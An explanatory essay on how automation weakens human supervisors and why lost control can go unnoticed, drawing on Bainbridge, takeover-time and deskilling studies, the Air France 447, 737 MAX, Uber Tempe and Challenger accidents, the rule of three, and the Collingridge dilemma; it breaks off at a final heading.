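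The result depends on two assumptions. First, safety spending must be effective enough that the risk would fall if people kept their consumption constant and spent all further gains on safety. Second, each doubling of consumption must add less benefit than the last. If each doubling added at least as much as the last, people would keep choosing consumption over safety often enough to make disaster certain in the long run.

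Trammell and Aschenbrenner run an illustrative simulation that starts in 1949, with the current yearly risk set at 0.1% and the risk set to begin falling around the middle of this century. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Because they chose the inputs, these results are not forecasts.

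The result changes if the danger comes from developing technology, as with drawing from Bostrom's urn. Without any safety policy, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent on each stretch of it, so total risk falls if the yearly risk less than doubles and rises if it more than doubles. A complete halt is the safest course in this case. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), combines this danger with the danger from existing technology, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Growth can then be too fast, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. The abstract adds that the safest rate "may easily be high".

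Aschenbrenner was less confident in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he wrote alone. In his model, growth at first raised the risk and later improved the odds of survival. But if a larger economy added enough danger and research productivity fell fast enough, nothing could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

The model also assumes that everything speeds up at once, but a dangerous technology can advance faster than the laws and protective tools it needs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous part lowers a positive chance of long-term survival to zero. They also point out that their argument is not a case against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from the stricter regulation that richer people will pay for.

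In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one objector suggests that the argument fails if the coming peak in risk is high enough. Suppose today's risk is 0.01% a year, and ahead lie 20 years at 10% a year. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a 1,000-year wait, but only a 12% chance of surviving the peak if it went ahead now. But if people have to cross the same peak after waiting, the wait only adds to the danger, and crossing the peak in 10 years instead of 20 would raise the chance of surviving it from 12% to 35%. The choice depends on whether people would use the extra time to lower the peak. The objector also notes that a society can spend more on safety without slowing its growth, which is what most people worried about these risks are asking for.

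Competition is also a problem for this model. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another forum discussion, argues that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. As the world grew richer, a single planner who weighs everyone's consumption against everyone's survival would buy more safety, but two rival states might buy more weapons.

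## How automation weakens the people who supervise it

At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, and then people had to work out what was wrong. Most automated systems divide the work this way. The machine handles what its designers could foresee, while people watch it and step in when something else happens. Automation can make up for slow human reactions, but it also changes what people do all day, which affects how well they perform when they have to step in.

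### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often includes the hardest ones. They also have to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails.

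Operators need practice to stay skilled enough to take over from the automation, but the automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, whereas a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around its target. After years of watching a screen, a once-experienced operator may be a novice again. When the plant responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether it has a fault or he misjudged his last correction. He usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than average even though the lack of practice has left him with less.

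The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this. She also worried that the next generation of supervisors, unlike the first, would not have learned to run a plant by hand.

Watching for faults is also hard. People can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, so engineers add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers may ask operators to keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than an operator can, and from more information, the operator can't check them as they happen. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the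 company may have bought the computer because it didn't trust his judgement.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

Her argument combines four effects: people's attention fades, they lose track of the situation, they are slow to take over, and they lose skills. Researchers have since tested each one, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

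### Attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer made 12 double jumps each half-hour, and the volunteers had to press a key whenever they saw one. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each later half-hour.

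Bainbridge cited Mackworth for her claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim overstates his result, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But they had 24 jumps an hour to look for, while someone supervising a reliable machine may wait months for a fault. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

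### Awareness

A person can watch a display attentively and still not understand the situation. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with computer help ranging from none to full automation. They interrupted the task to ask questions about the situation, and later made the computer fail.

People who had worked with full automation could still report basic facts about the situation, but they understood less of what those facts meant and took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The effect was smaller when the computer only advised them or shared the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The effect appeared during a short experiment, so it doesn't depend on years of lost practice, and even a highly skilled supervisor could suffer from it on his first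 day.

### Takeover

When the driver of an automated car has to take over, they must notice, look up, judge the situation, return their hands and feet to the controls, and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

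Part of this delay is a choice, because drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Drivers took 3.95 seconds on average when the situation wasn't urgent, and 2.25 seconds when it was. Even in 2.25 seconds, a car going 100 km/h covers about 63 metres, 21 metres more than in the 1.5 seconds assumed earlier for someone who is already driving.

Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while looking at a screen without holding anything added 0.29. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. This suggests that the averages understate takeover times on real roads, since many of these studies tested people repeatedly and a real emergency may be the first time a driver has to take over.

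The averages understate the risk for other reasons too. They leave out drivers who never responded. Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep, than on the average one. And a fast response isn't necessarily a good one. Zhang and colleagues point to studies in which drivers with little time took over quickly but then braked or swerved dangerously.

### Skill

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator, with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, but only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, switched off.

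The pilots could still fly the aircraft well by hand. While arriving at an unfamiliar airport using only basic instruments, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses. They missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in locating the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

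The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the others, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, half of them at least four times. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.)

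Pilots whose thoughts had wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. But people prone to daydreaming might do worse anyway, and nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found better evidence in 1971 that unused skills fade. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees could still handle the controls nearly as well, but they had forgotten many of the procedures.

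Colonoscopies provide a more direct test, because clinics record what doctors find. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

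There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains this result. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many of these examinations as before. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived. Either they had lost more skill within three months than the AI could make up for, or something else, perhaps different patients or busier doctors, had lowered the rate both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination didn't change.

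A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Examinations with at least one growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
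| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, both groups then did about as well without it as they had at the start. A modest loss is still possible, because the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth without AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher after using it than before. In Poland, the best estimate was 31% lower.

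*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Lost skill is therefore the least certain of the four effects, at least over a few months. People forget procedures they never use, but it's much less clear how quickly they forget them when they watch a machine carry them out every day.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

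Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As long as the automation worked, people performed better and usually had less work as machines took over more of a task. When it failed, they performed worse, and they also understood less of what was going on. These losses were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A pilot would therefore lose little by relying on a display that shows his speed is falling, but he could lose more by relying on a system that decides how to respond.

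The researchers counted which results were statistically significant, so their analysis doesn't show how large the losses are. Many such experiments also use simplified tasks. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they had not found this trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Experience and good training may protect people from some of these effects, though the pilots in the following accidents had plenty of experience.

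### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The times below come from the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft did | What the pilots could know |
|---|---|---|
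| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic throttle. | They heard the autopilot disconnect and saw wrong speeds, but no message told them the speeds were unreliable. |
| 2:10:51 | It had climbed steeply and was now entering a stall. | A stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. |
| About 2:11:45 | It was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. | The captain had just returned. The stall warning stopped. |
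| 2:14:28 | It hit the sea, killing everyone on board. | |

The original fault, a wrong speed on the main left-hand display, lasted only 29 seconds. The pilots could have kept the aircraft safe by leaving the engine power and the angle of the nose roughly as they were. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up and mostly kept it there. The A330's flight-envelope protection would normally have prevented a stall, but it relies on the speed readings and had switched off when the autopilot did.

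The stall warning then misled them. The aircraft's computers treated measured speeds below 60 knots as invalid, so the warning stopped when the readings fell below that. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The whole sequence took less than four and a half minutes, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight within the first minute.

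The BEA also looked at 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost their speed readings in a similar way. All of those crews landed safely, so pilots could deal with this fault, but the airline had not prepared this crew for it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. If the sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to flip two other switches, which cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

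Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, official guidance allowed four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the tail moving, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

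Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. A stall warning began to shake the captain's control column as the aircraft left the ground, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had no way of knowing it existed. The captain corrected it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and had turned off the two switches, but they had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help.

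After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded airlines to use those switches. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, MCAS first acted at 5:40:00 UTC, less than two minutes after take-off, and the crew used the switches about 40 seconds later. By then the tail had moved a long way. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the forces on the tail were too strong for the pilots to wind it back by hand. At about 5:43:11 they seem to have switched the motor back on and tried to correct the tail electrically. Nine seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed within half a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

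Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and its faulty inputs. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS had started the sequence, but argued that the final report didn't adequately cover how the crew had handled the engines and airspeed. Both positions can be right. A calm crew that understood the system accurately could probably have saved the aircraft. Boeing assumed such a crew when it designed the system, but it gave the first crew no information about MCAS, and the second crew had very little time to use what they knew.

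### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 43 miles per hour (69 km/h). Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crossing. A person sat in the driver's seat to watch the car and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
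|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing its classification, and discarded her past movements each time | Was still looking down, with no alert from the car |
| 1.2 | Determined that it would hit her, but held off braking for one second | Looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down | |
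| 0.02 | | Took the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. It had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, but drivers need more than two seconds on average to take over in an urgent situation.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg from about 108 metres away. By the formula used earlier, an alert driver at that speed needs about 55 metres to stop. In the dark, a person would have seen her later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. A few months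 before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video recordings of them.

In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber years earlier. The operator had some control, since she could have looked up and braked. But Uber's design depended on one person paying full attention, night after night, to a car that rarely required her to intervene.

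### Fewer emergencies, handled worse

None of this shows that automation makes people less safe overall. Suppose pilots without automation face 100 emergencies in every million flights and mishandle 1% of them, which causes one crash. Automation then prevents 95 of the 100 emergencies, but the pilots get so little practice that they mishandle 10% of the other five. The crash rate halves to one in every two million flights, although the pilots are now ten times as likely to mishandle an emergency. They would have to be 20 times as likely for the crash rate to return to its original level.

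This is the strongest reply to Bainbridge, and falling accident rates among highly automated airliners support it. Accidents such as Air France 447 are poor evidence against it, because nobody investigates the crashes that automation prevented.

But the reply depends on automation removing emergencies without creating many new ones, and MCAS created one that earlier 737s couldn't have had. The reply also depends on the gains in routine work being as large as they appear. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a combined analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20%. If doctors' unaided detection rate had dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%, raising it by 20% would bring it back to only about 27%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of these trials made AI look better than it was, because they compared it with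 doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it. The Norwegian results make this less likely.

The reply also doesn't excuse companies from training their pilots, because automation can be worth having and still leave the people supervising it badly prepared. In the example above, if practice brought the pilots' error rate for the remaining emergencies back down to 1%, there would be one crash in every 20 million flights instead of one in every two million.

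### What training and design can recover

Giving people some of the work back appears to help. In a 1996 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automatic engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. The participants detected few of its failures during the first 40 minutes. They then did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, and caught significantly more failures after the automation came back on. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators should run the plant themselves for a short time in every shift. Mackworth also found that his volunteers kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

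Training helps only if it covers the right things. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulated failures than those who didn't. They suggest this is because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases instead of how to diagnose a new one. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported that pilots who trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios did better in a surprise test than pilots who practised a predictable set. Since 2019, US airline pilots have also had to practise recovering from full stalls in simulators, a change prompted partly by accidents like Air France 447.

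Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control about 1.4 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual alert, though only a handful of studies made this comparison. They argue that developing new types of alert would now bring little benefit, and that it would be better to train drivers and give them more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

Designers can also make failures easier to see. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". By contrast, the stall warning on Air France 447 stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

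After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack became too high, and never to push the nose down so far that pilots couldn't counter it by pulling back on the control column. The US regulator also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. The design changes did more than the training could, because they made a bad sensor much less likely to cause an emergency.

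Some failures happen too fast for any of this to help. Bainbridge argued that a process that can go wrong within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

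## Why lost control may go unnoticed until something fails

Bainbridge's advice not to build processes that people can't correct in time helps only if someone knows which processes those are, and often nobody does. At Three Mile Island, the valves on the backup pumps had probably been shut since a test two days before the accident. The plant ran normally during that time, so its operation gave the operators no sign that they had lost a safeguard.

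People sometimes express this worry by saying that humans remain in control until they are not. Read literally, the sentence is trivially true, so it is informative only if it stands for a further claim. That could be the *threshold claim*, that control ends at a definite point; the *erosion claim*, that people lose control gradually without noticing; or the *irreversibility claim*, that they can't get it back.

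A loss of control may involve crossing a threshold, go unnoticed, or be irreversible, and each can be true without the others. A driver who skids on ice crosses a threshold, but she feels it at once and usually recovers. A pilot whose manual flying skills fade from disuse may not notice, but practice can restore them. Campaigners often conflate these claims. For example, Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* predicts that people will gradually hand decisions to AI systems, for convenience or profit, and that the change will be effectively irreversible by the time they notice. Evidence that people are gradually handing over decisions would not establish that they will notice too late to reverse the change.

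### The last point of intervention

The *last point of intervention* is the latest moment at which an available human action would still prevent the harm. It comes before the harm because actions take time to work. If a car is heading for a wall at 100 km/h, needs 55 metres to stop and has no room to steer round the wall, it passes this point 55 metres away, about two seconds before it would hit the wall at that speed. After that, the car is still undamaged and its brakes still work, but it will hit the wall. Because the driver also needs about 1.5 seconds to react, he has to see the wall about 3.5 seconds before he would reach it.

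An attentive driver would have needed about 2.9 seconds to react and stop Uber's test car in Tempe, but the car's warning came far too late for that.

The last point of intervention depends on what people can do, so it can move even if the machine behaves exactly as before. An empty lane beside the wall gives the driver more time, and worn brakes give him less. On the space shuttle, nobody could shut down the solid-fuel boosters once they were burning, and the crew had no way to escape until the boosters burned out. If a booster had a dangerous fault, the last point of intervention was before ignition.

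### Control by degrees

If the driver brakes 50 metres from the wall instead of 55, he hits it at about 30 km/h, and if he brakes at 40 metres, he hits it at about 52 km/h. Once he is closer than 55 metres, he can no longer avoid a collision, but he can still decide how bad it is. Control in general has no cutoff as sharp as the one for avoiding the collision.

Feedback control can weaken gradually and still end at an exact point, where the growth rate times the delay reaches 1. Just short of that limit, a well-tuned controller still brings the system back to its target, so anyone who looks only at the results will think nothing is wrong. To find out how close the limit is, they would have to measure the delay, or disturb the system and see how slowly it recovers.

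There is no formula like this for institutions. A benefits office that uses software to screen claims may keep the legal power to overrule it long after the last employee who could process a claim by hand has retired. The office can lose control even if there is no particular day on which that happened. It is more useful to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the staff could process next week's claims if someone switched the software off tonight.

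### What a clean record proves

Most people would answer such doubts by pointing to a good safety record. How much a clean record proves depends on its length. Suppose every trial carries the same small probability p of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), and this falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, which is 2.996. After n clean trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p is therefore about

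p = 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has lost none of her first 100 patients can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

A driverless fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than NHTSA's 2025 estimate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

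That figure assumes the cars have no fatal crashes. If they have them at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock point out that the safer the cars are, the harder their fatality rate is to estimate, because there are fewer failures to count.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are almost exactly the distance required, but people have died in at least two crashes involving its cars. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck him, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025).

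With two deaths instead of none, the required distance rises to about 570 million miles. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because it includes deaths that other drivers caused, and because the national rate counts a death in a two-car crash once rather than once per car. Still, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

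Researchers can say much more about common crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reported that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million miles, according to Clubic. In Austin, the cars crashed 4% more often than people did. This independent evidence is useful, but it applies to deaths only if the same faults cause minor and fatal crashes.

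The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent and that nothing changes. Cars in a robotaxi fleet share their software, so one bad update could affect all of them on the same day, however many miles the previous version had driven. The surroundings can change too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car with a clean record from autumn and winter that will now drive the same roads in spring and summer. Assessors can rely on the old record only to the extent that they can justify believing the new conditions are no more dangerous.

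### Even odds of another run as long

"95% confidence" means that a system with a higher accident rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It's easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the system is safe enough. To get that probability, we need a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses how different these two kinds of confidence are.

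Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, in which every failure rate from zero upwards is equally likely. If a program has then run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

P = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million.

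The exact chances depend on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini call the one they used "rather unrealistic", and it gives a lot of weight to very high failure rates. A prior proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the failure rate, gives more weight to low rates and raises the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure to 71%. But the chance of another million is still only about 3%.

Much stronger prior beliefs can close the gap, but then the test adds almost nothing to the observer's confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a program survive 1,000 hours and then gives it even odds of surviving a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it about a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test.

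Critical software is required to be far more reliable than anyone can confirm by testing. For airliners, the usual limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The limit needs to be this strict because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. When many copies of a system are in use, they can build up a long record of reliable operation, but that record can end abruptly. American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 1990, when a software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

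Almost two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more hours of testing, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was accurate. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. How much anyone can justifiably claim depends on the system and the evidence available, and both can improve.

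### Russell's chicken

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that however often something has happened, it doesn't follow logically that it will happen again. Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

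After 100 days, a chicken that knew the rule of three would conclude that its daily risk was at most 3%. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes that the risk is the same every day. The farmer is fattening the chicken, so each meal brings its death closer while adding to its evidence that he means well. To judge its risk, the chicken needs to know why he feeds it, because more meals would only make it more confident.

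Safety records are still useful evidence. We rely on induction whenever we cross a bridge, and we are usually right. But a record is much better evidence when someone also understands what produced it and can say whether the same causes still apply.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing anyone. That record alone was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the risk at NASA ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By the end of the programme, shuttles had flown 135 times and two crews had died, about one in every 68 flights.

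NASA had evidence besides the number of safe flights. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the designers intended hot gas never to reach them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, calculated that the ring would still have sealed the joint, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they expanded the range of damage they considered normal.

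The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that people had followed the procedures, contrary to the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, each decision departed only slightly from the one before, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that the decision was sound. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort for the next.

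The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the cold. They did not want to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers.

The evidence looked weak that night because the engineers had searched for a pattern only among the flights with damage, and some of those had been warm. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches with joints colder than 65°F (18°C) had suffered damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. NASA had the time and means to stop the launch, and the information was in its files, but nobody had put the data together in a way that showed how little safety margin was left.

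### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation working within three boundaries. Crossing the first leads to bankruptcy, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can cope with, and crossing the third causes an accident. Managers see costs every week and workers feel the effort every day, but neither gets much warning that the accident boundary is close until they cross it. So when people make sensible decisions to save money and effort, they tend to move the organisation towards an accident.

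Backups make a gradual loss of control harder to see. Suppose a plant's staff make ten serious errors a year, and three independent checks each catch 90% of the errors that reach them. One error in 1,000 gets past all three, so the plant has an average of one accident a century. If managers drop a check to save money, the rate rises to one a decade, but there is still about a 60% chance that the next five years will pass without an accident. Managers can then cite that clean record as a reason to drop a second check, which raises the rate to about one accident a year.

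Rasmussen's examples included the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized just outside the harbour, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light to show whether they were closed. Captains at the company had asked for such lights, but managers had turned them down. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983 and come to no harm.

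Rasmussen's model is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because an organisation can't use it to find the boundary. The fall in airline accidents shows that drift isn't inevitable and that regulators and airlines can counteract it for decades. But they need information from sources other than accidents, which have become too rare to guide day-to-day decisions.

### Technologies that become hard to change

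The irreversibility claim needs separate evidence, because an organisation that notices its drift can usually turn back. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that whole societies often struggle to do this, because of a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

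Leaded petrol shows how hard a late change can be. American filling stations began selling it in 1923. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and some doctors warned about exhaust fumes. Yet the United States did not ban it in road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The case doesn't quite fit the dilemma, because people had evidence of the danger while change was still easy. The companies that profited from the additive disputed that evidence, so ignorance was only part of the problem.

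Late correction can also be fairly quick. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987 and later to phase them out, which was easier because manufacturers could produce substitutes. The dilemma therefore supports the claim that control becomes harder to regain the longer people wait, but not the stronger claim that its loss is irreversible.

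Collingridge advised favoring technologies that are cheap to change and actively looking for mistakes. Staged deployment follows the same idea. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless cars called confidence bootstrapping. The operator limits the risk at first, and a growing record of safe driving supports stronger predictions about safety. This approach works less well against harms that appear only at scale, such as a fault that jams a whole city's traffic once most cars have it.

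### The objection from hindsight

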